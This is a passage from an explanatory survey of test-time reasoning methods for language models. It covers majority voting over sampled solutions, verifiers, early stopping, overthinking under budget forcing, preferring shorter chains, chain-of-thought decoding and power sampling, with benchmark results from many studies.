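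Comparisons between methods should also account for how much computation each one used. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) limited Qwen3-8B to 512 output tokens per GSM8K problem. It scored 93.1% with its thinking mode off and 56.9% with it on. Only 37.4% of the replies in thinking mode finished within the limit, and 99.0% of those were correct, compared with 31.8% of those cut off. Thinking mode therefore scored lower mostly because it ran out of tokens. It caught up at a limit of 2,048 tokens, but it then used an average of 744 tokens per problem, compared with 153 with thinking off. The answer to a school arithmetic problem takes only a few tokens, so the model was almost certainly writing out its working even with thinking off.

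## How does voting over sampled solutions work?

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing greedy decoding with self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over sampled solutions. They reasoned that a hard problem usually has several routes to its correct answer, so sound solutions should agree with each other more often than faulty ones. When this assumption fails, voting can make the answer worse.

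### From samples to an answer

The procedure has four steps:

1. Prompt the model for a chain of thought, using worked examples or an instruction.
2. Sample m solutions at a temperature above zero, so that they differ.
3. Extract the final answer from each solution. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues took the first number after "The answer is".
4. Return the most frequent answer.

In one GSM8K problem, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, one after 20 miles and the other 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between them. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60, left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. One sampled solution calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another put the second stop at mile 45 and calculated 45 − 20 = 25. These two reached the same correct answer by different routes, so they would outvote the greedy solution.

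As a formula, the method returns

arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where aᵢ is the final answer of solution i, and 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the votes for a, and "arg max" picks the answer with the most.

The count estimates how likely the model is to reach each answer by any route. If r stands for a chain of thought, then

P(a | question) = Σᵣ P(r, a | question)

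where the sum runs over every possible chain. There are far too many chains to add up, but the share of samples that end in a is an estimate of the total. Suppose the most likely chain has a probability of 0.05 and ends in 40, while ten other chains, each with a probability of 0.03, end in 25. The single best chain gives 40, but the model is six times as likely to reach 25.

### The original results

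Wang and colleagues tested UL2, LaMDA, PaLM and two versions of Codex, which they counted as GPT-3 models. They used the same eight arithmetic examples as Wei and colleagues, sampled 40 solutions to each question at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, and averaged the results over 10 runs.

| Model | GSM8K, greedy (%) | GSM8K, vote (%) | StrategyQA, greedy (%) | StrategyQA, vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
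| UL2, 20 billion | 4.1 | 7.3 | 53.3 | 54.9 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 17.1 | 27.7 | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5 | 74.4 | 75.3 | 81.6 |
| Codex, earlier version | 14.6 | 23.4 | 56.7 | 61.7 |
| Codex, later version | 60.1 | 78.0 | 73.4 | 79.8 |

Voting also helped without worked examples. When the prompt contained only "Let's think step by step", voting raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 43.0% to 69.2%. But UL2 scored 0% with or without voting when asked to join the last letters of four words.

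On some tasks, writing out steps lowered accuracy, but voting more than made up for the loss. On e-SNLI, a benchmark where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% with direct answers, 81.0% with one chain of thought and 88.4% with a vote over 40 chains. But voting used far more computation than answering directly, which PaLM did only once per question.

Wang and colleagues plotted accuracy for 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 samples. Accuracy rose with the number of samples but soon levelled off, and they suggest starting with 5 or 10 to get most of the benefit. On the algebra problems in AQuA, UL2 scored 19.7% with one sample, 24.9% with five, 25.3% with ten and 26.9% with 40. Greedy decoding scored 23.6%, more than a single random sample, so part of the gain from voting only made up for that difference.

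They also compared voting with other ways to use several generations:

- Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most likely unfinished texts, extends each one and again keeps the best. As the number of texts rose from one to ten, UL2's accuracy on AQuA fell from 23.6% to 16.1%. A vote over the ten finished texts scored 21.2%, less than the 25.3% for ten random samples, because beam search produces less varied solutions. On MultiArith the differences were about one point or less, and beam search was slightly ahead with five texts.
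- Sample-and-rank draws the same number of samples as self-consistency but returns the one with the highest probability. It improved the earlier version of Codex much less than voting did.
- Changing the order of the worked examples 40 times, with greedy decoding each time, gave LaMDA 19.2% on GSM8K after a vote, compared with 27.7% for self-consistency.

### Should some votes count for more?

One refinement is to give more weight to solutions that are more probable under the model. Wang and colleagues tried several rules on PaLM's solutions to GSM8K.

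| Score for each answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Number of votes | 74.4 |
| Sum of length-adjusted probabilities | 74.1 |
| Sum of raw probabilities | 59.9 |
| Average of raw probabilities | 56.3 |
| Average of length-adjusted probabilities | 22.1 |

The raw probability of a solution is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks rapidly with length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, one solution of 50 tokens has as much weight as about 190 solutions of 100 tokens. Adjusting for length removes this distortion, but the adjusted probabilities were so similar that adding them was almost the same as counting votes. Averaging the probabilities for each answer ignores how many solutions reached it, so an answer that appears once can beat one that appears 30 times.

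The model's probabilities were thus a poor guide to which solutions were correct. Agreement was a better guide, since accuracy was higher on questions where more of the samples agreed. A narrow win can therefore be a sign that the answer is doubtful. Because a vote needs no answer key, researchers have also used votes as training rewards. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines this use.

### The arithmetic of a vote

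Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others. With three votes, the correct answer wins if it gets two or three of them, which has probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If p is 0.6, accuracy with three votes is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. It rises to 0.683 with five votes and about 0.98 with 101. If p is 0.4, accuracy falls to 0.352 with three votes, 0.317 with five and about 0.02 with 101. In a benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of question, voting would make the model right more often on one half and wrong more often on the other, so average accuracy would stay at 50% however many samples the model drew.

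With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half of the votes. Suppose it has a probability of 0.3, and seven wrong answers have a probability of 0.1 each. Any one sample is probably wrong, but the wrong votes are spread over seven answers. With three votes and ties broken at random, accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.342. With 100 votes, it is at least 0.96, according to a theorem in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025). If one wrong answer instead has a probability of 0.4, the same theorem puts accuracy below 0.001 with 1,000 votes.

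As more solutions are sampled, the vote on each question converges on the model's most likely answer, whether it is right or wrong. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives this from the law of large numbers, since each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability. Even independent samples can favour the same wrong answer, which remains a problem for reasoning models.

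Bay and Yearick measured the effect of voting using 256 solutions to each MATH-500 problem from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. A single solution was correct about 27% of the time. Voting raised accuracy to 45% with about 64 samples, and adding more changed it little. More than half of the solutions were correct on only 20% of the problems, so in over half of the vote's successes, the correct answer won without an absolute majority. At least one solution was correct on 88% of the problems, so a perfect way of choosing among the samples would have nearly doubled the vote's score.

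### Answers that a program cannot count

Voting is simple when the answer is a number or a letter, but two good summaries of the same report rarely match word for word, so each would get one vote. For code, researchers can run the programs and group those that produce the same output, but many other tasks have no such test.

In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) put all the responses into one prompt and ask the model to select the most consistent one. If the answers are lists of names, for example, the model can choose the list whose names appear most often in the others, even if no two lists are identical.

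They tested this with eight responses per question. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% with this method, compared with 90.4% for an ordinary vote and 85.7% for greedy decoding. On a benchmark of database queries, GPT-3.5 scored 45.5% without running any queries, almost the same as the 45.6% from running them and grouping them by their results. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat popular falsehoods, the share of PaLM 2-L's answers that an automatic judge rated truthful rose from 62.1% with greedy decoding to 67.7%.

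The model counts votes imperfectly. With 16 responses instead of eight, accuracy on GSM8K fell, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the longer prompt and to counting mistakes. Consistency is also not always the best criterion. For summaries of government reports, asking for the most detailed response gave better scores than asking for the most consistent one, though the scores measured only overlap with a reference summary.

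*Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) turns each response into a list of numbers, so that responses with similar meanings lie close together, and treats a dense cluster as a sign of agreement. This avoids asking a model to choose among the responses.

### Stopping once the votes agree

Forty samples take roughly 40 times as much computation as one, and on an easy question nearly all of them give the same answer. In *Let's Sample Step by Step*, Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023) therefore draw samples one at a time and stop when the most common answer is unlikely to change.

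Their rule compares only the two most common answers. It starts by assuming that every possible split between them is equally likely. After each vote, the program calculates the probability that the model is more likely to give the leading answer than the runner-up, and it stops sampling when this exceeds 0.95. If the first three votes agree, the probability is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94, so the program draws another sample. If the fourth also agrees, the probability is about 0.97 and the program stops. If the runner-up has one vote, the leader needs six for the program to stop. If each has four votes, the probability is 0.5 and sampling continues, up to a maximum of 40 samples on most tasks.

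Across 17 benchmarks and three models, this used 3.3 times fewer samples on average and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points. GPT-3.5 needed an average of 10 samples instead of 40. Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, needed about 22.

Later rules differ mainly in what they count as enough agreement:

- *Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024) draws samples in small batches and stops when a whole batch agrees.
- Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues (2025), in *CGES*, also take into account the model's confidence in each response. On five benchmarks they cut the average number of samples from 16.0 to 6.7, with accuracy within 0.4 points of the full vote.
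- Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, allow for answers that have not appeared yet. With OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, an average of three samples on MATH-500 matched a fixed ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed 100.

Early stopping reduces computation by less than it reduces the number of samples because, as Komiyama and colleagues point out, the skipped samples are mostly on easy questions, where solutions tend to be short. Drawing samples one after another can also take longer than drawing them all at once. Early stopping only reaches the result of the full vote sooner, so it does not help when the model's most likely answer is wrong.

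### Choosing with a verifier

When a verifier chooses among the solutions, as it did for Cobbe and colleagues on GSM8K, it can select a correct answer that appears only once. Researchers call this best-of-n selection, where n is the number of sampled solutions.

Lightman and colleagues trained a verifier to judge individual steps. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral, and the verifier learned to predict the labels. Its score for a solution is the probability that every step is correct, calculated by multiplying the probabilities for each step. The researchers compared this verifier with one trained on final answers and with a majority vote, using 100 solutions to each of 234 problems from recent American exams.

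| Exam | Majority vote (%) | Verifier trained on final answers (%) | Verifier trained on steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| AP Chemistry | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| AMC 10 and 12 (competition mathematics) | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| All problems | 61.3 | 63.8 | 72.9 |

The verifier trained on final answers was less accurate than the vote on three of the four exams, and was more accurate overall only because of the competition problems. The two verifiers had different training data, but the one trained on steps also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

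Verifiers help most on questions where voting fails. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compared the two methods on questions with both correct and incorrect solutions among 32 samples. On Countdown, a number puzzle, the verifier reduced wrong choices from 24.7% to 3.1%. But when most of a question's samples were correct, voting was nearly perfect and the verifier added nothing.

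A program can also combine voting with verifier scores, which protects against a wrong solution that happens to get a very high score. Cobbe and colleagues got their best results by taking a majority vote among the top 3 to 5 of 100 solutions, or about the top 30 of 3,200. In *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026), weighting each vote by the verifier's score beat picking the top-scoring solution by more than 10 points. Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain from weighted voting with their step verifier, perhaps because its top-scoring solution was already reliable.

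Selecting a solution with a weak verifier can be less accurate than taking a majority vote. When Komiyama and colleagues drew five solutions to each 2025 AIME problem from GPT-OSS-20B, the majority vote scored 85.4%, ahead of several reward models (a kind of verifier) and of language models acting as judges. The next-best method scored 82.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Picking a correct solution whenever the five included one would have scored 91.0%.

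Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, worked out when a verifier's judgement should overrule the vote. Suppose answers with three of four votes are correct 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) and answers with one vote are correct 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4). The first odds are 12 times the second, so a favourable verdict on the one-vote answer should overturn the vote only if the verifier is more than 12 times as likely to give that verdict to a correct answer as to a wrong one.

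They tested this with small open models, drawing four samples per question and calling a checker only when the samples disagreed. With a stronger model as the checker, accuracy rose above the majority vote by 5.0 points on GSM8K, 5.9 on MATH-500 and 3.5 on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. When each model checked its own samples, accuracy fell by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points. The models approved their own solutions roughly ten times as often as the stronger checker did, so their approval was weak evidence that a solution was sound.

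Half of the test questions were altered versions that the stronger checker had answered correctly while Agrawal and colleagues were building the test, which could have favoured it. But the checker also beat the vote by 2.8 to 6.7 points on the original questions alone. The researchers had designed a detailed form for it to fill in, listing the facts and conditions behind each solution, but it did better still when it could reason freely. So the gain came from using a stronger model, which might also have solved many of the problems by itself.

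## When do more samples or longer chains stop helping?

More samples help a vote only until it settles on the model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, further samples make the vote more likely to return it. Longer chains help when the model needs the room to finish its reasoning, but forcing it to continue after that can lower its accuracy.

### When wrong answers agree

Majority voting works better when the wrong samples are spread over different answers than when they agree on one. Suppose a prompt that first asks for general principles gives the correct answer to a question with probability 0.64 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.35 and 0.01. With "Let's think step by step", the probabilities are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The first prompt is more accurate for a single sample and for a vote of three (70.9% against 69.6%), but less accurate for a vote of five (75.7% against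 76.9%). The example comes from *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which compared eight prompting methods on six models and found that the simple step-by-step prompt usually overtook more elaborate ones as the number of samples grew.

Built-in reasoning seems to make a model's wrong answers agree with each other more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this on Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Their thinking can be switched on and off without changing the weights, so differences between the two modes cannot come from the models' size or training. Each model answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times in each mode. Including four other open models, the study collected 74,944 samples.

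Althoubi measured agreement among errors with a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers drawn from the samples for one question are the same. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose six of eight samples are wrong, four answering 12 and two answering 15. The index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 14/30, or about 0.47. It would be 1 if all six agreed and 0 if they all differed. These are averages over questions with at least two wrong answers. AMC is another American mathematics contest, easier than AIME.

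| Benchmark | 8B, thinking off | 8B, thinking on | 32B, thinking off | 32B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. Several of the differences could individually be due to chance, so the evidence is mainly that they all go in the same direction. Thinking also leaves fewer questions with wrong answers, and those questions may be unusual. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index was still higher with thinking on in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

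The experiment does not establish why this happens. Longer reasoning may remove slips in calculation, which differ from sample to sample, but leave misunderstandings, which recur. Another clue comes from a formula that Althoubi fitted to predict correct answers from six signs of confidence. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the answer's tokens made the formula rate the answer as more likely to be correct with thinking off, but less likely with thinking on. This may be because the chain has already determined the answer, right or wrong, by the time a reasoning model writes it. The larger model did not show this reversal.

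### Why voting still works on reasoning models

Voting should help less if errors agree more, but across all the models that Althoubi tested, it captured about a quarter of the possible improvement on MATH-500 whether or not they reasoned. Qwen3-8B's raw gains seem to show that voting helps less with thinking on, but the model also has much less room to improve in that mode. With thinking off, a vote over eight samples raised its accuracy from 84.4% to 89.4%, which was 32% of the possible 15.6-point gain. With thinking on, the vote raised accuracy from 94.8% to 96.4%, which was 31% of the possible 5.2-point gain.

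Thinking has two effects that roughly cancel. It makes wrong answers agree with each other more often, but it also leaves fewer questions where this matters, because the correct answer wins the vote whenever more than half of the samples are correct. For the two Qwen3 models, the average share of questions with fewer than half of the samples correct was 37% with thinking off and 14% with thinking on.

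Giving more weight to confident samples does not fix the remaining errors. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes, based on signals such as token probabilities and chain length, on eight model settings and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, five were significantly better, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. Confidence may still help decide when to stop sampling, as Aghazadeh and colleagues used it, because the aim there is to match the full vote with fewer samples.

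### Overruling the vote

Choosing better among the samples can help only if one of them is correct. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 recent competition problems: R1-8B (a small model from the DeepSeek-R1 family), gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. A majority vote over 16 samples was correct in 78.4% of cases, and at least one sample was correct in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the samples only 43% of the time. In the other 57%, even a perfect verifier could not have corrected the vote without new solutions.

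Ma and Zhang therefore generated eight more answers to each problem and replaced the voted answer if enough of them agreed on a different one. They counted rescues, where a wrong answer became right, separately from regressions, where a right answer became wrong. The change in accuracy is rescues minus regressions, divided by the number of cases.

More reasoning by the same model changed little. When five of the eight new answers had to agree to overrule the vote, they did so in 1.0% of cases and raised accuracy by 0.7 points. When seven had to agree, they never overruled it. On problems where the vote was wrong, the new answers usually split, and in 31% of cases at least five of them repeated the wrong answer. One would expect this if the new samples come from the same distribution as the old ones.

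Having the model write programs worked better. Running the programs produced 2.8 rescues and 0.7 regressions per 100 cases with a threshold of five out of eight, and 2.6 rescues and no regressions with a threshold of six. Many programs failed to produce a usable answer, which limited how often this method could change the vote. The experiment doesn't show whether running the code caused the improvement, since asking for a program may lead the model to a different approach.

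A second model can correct many more answers if it is stronger than the first. R1-8B scored 69.6% with its own vote and 83.6% when a different answer replaced that vote if at least five of eight samples from Qwen3-30B agreed on it. But a plain vote over the same eight Qwen3-30B samples scored 84.0%, so the 16 samples from the weaker model used extra computation without any visible benefit. Second models weaker than the first changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.5 points, which could all be due to chance.

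### What are eight votes worth?

People who vote over samples often worry that the votes are not independent. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, describes an attempt to deal with this in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO 3), a contest in which a program had five hours on one graphics processor to solve 50 olympiad-level problems. The effective sample size is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as N correlated ones. If the average correlation between two votes is ρ, it is

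N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With eight votes and a correlation of 0.3, this gives 8 / 3.1, or about 2.6.

Nitarach tried to reduce the correlation by giving different samples different instructions: to explore small cases first, to work backwards from the constraints, or to classify the problem before solving it. With the same ordinary prompt for all eight samples, gpt-oss-120b solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. With three mixtures of prompts, it solved 40, 40 and 38. With one alternative prompt for all eight samples, it solved 37, 39 and 36. Nitarach concludes that more diversity made the results worse, but the ordinary runs ranged from 34 to 42, so it is safer to conclude that diverse prompts gave no detectable benefit.

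Nitarach's explanation is that sampling at a high temperature had already removed the correlation. The evidence was a negative correlation on each of 19 questions that had both right and wrong samples. But for every such question, the formula used gives exactly −1/(N − 1), or −1/7 with eight samples, regardless of how many are correct, so these figures provide no information about the model.

The model draws each sample separately, so one correct sample does not make the next sample on the same question more likely to be correct. Independent samples therefore do not need decorrelating. Bay and Yearick checked this by comparing repeated sampling sessions on MATH-500 and found a correlation of about 0.0007 within a question. Samples pooled over many questions are correlated, however, because questions differ in difficulty. This correlation was between 0.41 and 0.61 in larger sets of samples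 from GSM8K and MATH.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 10% of the time on the other half, for an average of 50%. If one sample is correct, the question is probably easy, so another sample on it is probably correct too. The correlation between two samples on the same question is the variance of the success rates divided by the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, or 0.4² / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64. Eight samples per question then have an effective sample size of about 1.5.

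This number describes how precisely the samples measure the model's average accuracy over questions of this kind. Trying more questions therefore improves the measurement much more than taking more samples of each. The result of a vote on any one question depends on whether the correct answer is the most common, not on this number. A different prompt changes that result only if it makes a different answer the most common, and more varied samples may not do this.

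### Forcing a model to stop or continue

Instead of drawing more samples, a program can make one chain longer. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to control the length, called budget forcing. A reasoning model writes a marker when it has finished thinking and then gives its answer. To shorten the chain, the program inserts this marker once the chain reaches a limit. To lengthen it, the program blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three.

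Muennighoff and colleagues applied this to s1-32B, a model they had trained on 1,000 questions with written reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. It gained 3.0 points on GPQA Diamond and 0.4 on MATH-500. Accuracy on AIME stopped rising after about six uses of "Wait", and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

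*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most of the apparent benefit of longer chains to the length limit. A low limit cuts chains off before they reach an answer, so raising it improves accuracy. Adding "Wait" barely changed the answer on most problems, and on some the model switched back and forth between answers.

As Nie and colleagues found, a low token limit can make a model look much weaker than it is. When Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, raised the limit for the same model, Qwen3-8B, from 256 to 512 tokens on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 92.0%, mostly because more replies finished.

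Accuracy can fall when a program forces a model to continue reasoning well beyond its usual length, an effect researchers call overthinking. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested three small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. On GSM8K, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average chain length grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens. Accuracy fell to 70.3% when repeatedly inserting "Wait" stretched the chains to almost 16,000 tokens.

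Ghosal and colleagues found that the model's answers became more varied as it continued reasoning. They explain the rise and fall in accuracy with two bell curves, one for the model's answers and one for how much reward each answer earns. If the curves have different centres, widening the answer curve increases their overlap at first, but beyond a certain width most of the answers lie far from those that earn the most reward.

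On this account, part of the early gain comes from variety rather than better reasoning. This is compatible with Althoubi's finding that turning thinking on made wrong answers agree more, while making a model continue past its usual stopping point made its answers more varied again.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, used budget forcing on two 32-billion-parameter models and 60 AIME problems. The better model scored 37.8% with 2,000 tokens, 53.8% with 8,000, 55.8% with 12,000 and 54.9% with 16,000. The early gains are large, but the final drop is about half a problem. They also report 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right after 12,000 tokens. These counts are hard to accept because they imply a net loss of 55 correct answers on 60 problems, while accuracy fell by less than a point. The results are therefore better evidence of diminishing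 returns than of harm.

Averages can also hide losses on individual questions. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that larger budgets generally helped, but on 25.8% of GPQA questions, Llama-3 8B answered correctly at one budget and incorrectly at a larger one. Cut-off replies explain only part of this. Lucky guesses may explain more, since a model choosing among four options can be right at one budget and wrong at the next.

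### Why the shortest chain is often right

Chains also vary in length without intervention. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, drew 20 samples per question from four reasoning models. They compared the average accuracy of the shortest, the longest and a random chain on three mathematics contests with 30 problems each.

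| Model | Shortest chain (%) | Random chain (%) | Longest chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 |
| R1-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 |
| R1-670B | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 |

The shortest chains were up to 34.5 points more accurate than the longest. Their advantage over randomly chosen chains was smaller, and on GPQA Diamond the largest model gained nothing from choosing the shortest chain.

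Hard questions still drew longer chains, with models writing up to 2.9 times as many tokens on them as on easy ones. Shorter chains were more often correct only when compared with other chains for the same question. Even that pattern doesn't prove that length causes mistakes, because a model that has gone wrong may keep searching. On the mathematics problems, R1-32B's correct chains averaged 95 words or phrases that suggest a change of direction, such as "wait" and "alternatively", while its incorrect chains averaged 352. *The Deterministic Horizon* cites similar work on "underthinking", in which models abandon lines of reasoning too early, so a long chain can contain many short attempts.

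Hassid and colleagues turned the pattern into a voting method. A program starts k chains at once, stops them all when the first m finish, and takes a vote among those m, with ties going to the shortest chain. On the mathematics contests, the method with m = 3 was more accurate than a full majority vote for the same number of thinking tokens, and up to 33% faster. With m = 1, it could match the full vote with up to 40% fewer tokens, but the full vote usually did better when the budget was large. The method needs no verifier, and it saves the most when a few chains run for a long time.

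### Dividing a fixed budget

A stronger model is often a better use of computation than more samples from a weaker one. In the AIMO 3 experiments, which gave both models the same hardware and time limit, gpt-oss-120b solved an average of 39.3 problems with eight samples per problem, and gpt-oss-20b solved 31.0. With 32 samples, the smaller model solved only 26, because each attempt had less time and the accuracy of single attempts fell from 61% to 52%. The larger model uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, compared with 3.6 billion for the smaller one, so it needs less computation than its name suggests. Ma and Zhang also found that eight samples from Qwen3-30B beat 16 from R1-8B by more than 14 points.

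Letting a model reason fully is usually a better first step than drawing more samples from it. In Althoubi's results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, one sample with thinking on scored 94.8% and used about 5,250 tokens, while a vote over eight samples with thinking off scored 89.4% and used about 9,600. Drawing seven more samples with thinking on would use about 37,000 more tokens and raise the score by 1.6 points. Muennighoff and colleagues found the same pattern on harder questions, where a vote over as many as 64 samples from the model they started with was still less accurate than s1-32B.

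Once a chain has reached its natural end, starting another is better than forcing the first to continue. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, Ghosal and colleagues report up to 22% higher accuracy from a vote over several separate chains than from one extended chain. This comparison overstates the benefit of voting, because extending a chain that far itself lowers accuracy, but it is still relevant to anyone who would extend a chain by repeatedly adding "Wait".

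The number of samples worth drawing depends on their purpose. Bay and Yearick calculate that about two per question are enough to measure a model's average accuracy, and that any further compute is better used on more questions. When the samples are used for a vote, more of them help only until the leading answer is stable, which takes a few dozen at most in their data. If a reliable program can check each answer, as with a proof in a formal language, more samples can keep helping for much longer.

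*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) proposes dividing a fixed total number of samples among questions according to how uncertain the model is about each. This gives fewer samples to easy questions, where the vote is already settled, but it would also give fewer to questions on which the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Questions with a close vote would get more samples, but those may produce a majority for a wrong answer.

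## Can decoding draw out reasoning without a special prompt or further training?

Drawing more samples or extending a chain helps only if the model writes out its reasoning. A base model often goes straight to an answer unless prompted otherwise. But it also gives some probability to worked solutions, so choosing tokens differently may find them. Chain-of-thought decoding does this by starting the answer with less likely tokens. Power sampling favours complete solutions that have a high probability under the model, and in some tests it has come close to the results of reinforcement learning.

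### Starting with a different token

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, gave models a question followed by "A:", with no worked examples or instruction to reason. Their method takes the most likely first tokens, usually ten, and continues each with greedy decoding. It then returns the answer the model gives with the most confidence.

In one GSM8K problem, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs 60% of that price. With greedy decoding, PaLM 2-L answered $60. When decoding began with the tenth most likely first token, "We", the model calculated the full price of $80, subtracted a discount of $16 and correctly answered $64. Most of the decoding paths led to $60, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer.

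The program measures confidence only on the tokens of the final answer:

Δ = (1/n) Σₜ (p₁(t) − p₂(t))

where n is the number of tokens in the answer, and p₁(t) and p₂(t) are the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at position t. If these are 0.90 and 0.05 for the first digit and 0.80 and 0.10 for the second, Δ is (0.85 + 0.70)/2, or about 0.78. For Kylar's glasses, Δ was 0.029 for the greedy answer and 0.994 for the worked one.

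The most confident of the ten paths contained a chain of thought for 88 of the first 100 GSM8K questions. Choosing that path gave 72% accuracy, compared with 44% for greedy decoding and 37% for choosing the path with the highest overall probability. Choosing by confidence seems to help largely because it separates paths with reasoning from paths without it. That would fit Althoubi's finding that weighting votes by confidence did not help reasoning models, which nearly always write a chain of thought.

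On all of GSM8K, chain-of-thought decoding raised accuracy from 34.8% to 63.2% for PaLM 2-L and from 9.9% to 25.1% for Mistral-7B, a small open model. Self-consistency with ten samples and no special prompt reached only 40.6% and 12.9%, because the first token was nearly always the start of a direct answer. An ordinary step-by-step instruction with a single greedy path worked better than chain-of-thought decoding for PaLM 2-L (75.1%) but worse for Mistral (17.5%). When Wang and Zhou combined the instruction with their method and added up the confidence behind each answer, PaLM 2-L scored 87.0%, slightly above the 85.3% for self-consistency with the same instruction.

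The method helped less when a problem needed more steps. On the coin-flip task, PaLM 2-L's accuracy rose from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four. The model wrote out the steps but failed to track the coin's state correctly. Wang and Zhou conclude that on familiar problems, prompts mostly bring out reasoning the model can already do, while on unusual ones the worked examples also teach it a procedure. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) later made their decoding method part of a training method.

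### Raising whole solutions to a power

Power sampling is designed to draw each complete solution with probability proportional to p^α, where p is the solution's probability under the model and α is greater than one. This makes solutions that were already probable more common. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) used α = 4.

Lowering the temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but one token at a time. Suppose a solution can begin with token A, which has a probability of 0.4, or token B, which has 0.6. A has one possible continuation and B has three equally likely ones, so the complete solutions have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Power sampling with α = 2 squares these, giving 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for B, so it chooses A with probability 0.16/0.28, or 0.57. A temperature of 0.5 squares the token probabilities, giving 0.16 and 0.36, so it chooses A with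 probability 0.16/0.52, or 0.31. With α = 4, the probability of choosing A rises to 0.84 under power sampling, but at the matching temperature of 0.25 it falls to 0.16.

Low temperature therefore favours a token that is likely now, even if it leads to many improbable solutions. Power sampling takes into account what can follow, which could help a model avoid a likely first step that doesn't lead to any one probable solution. However, a single probable continuation can also be wrong.

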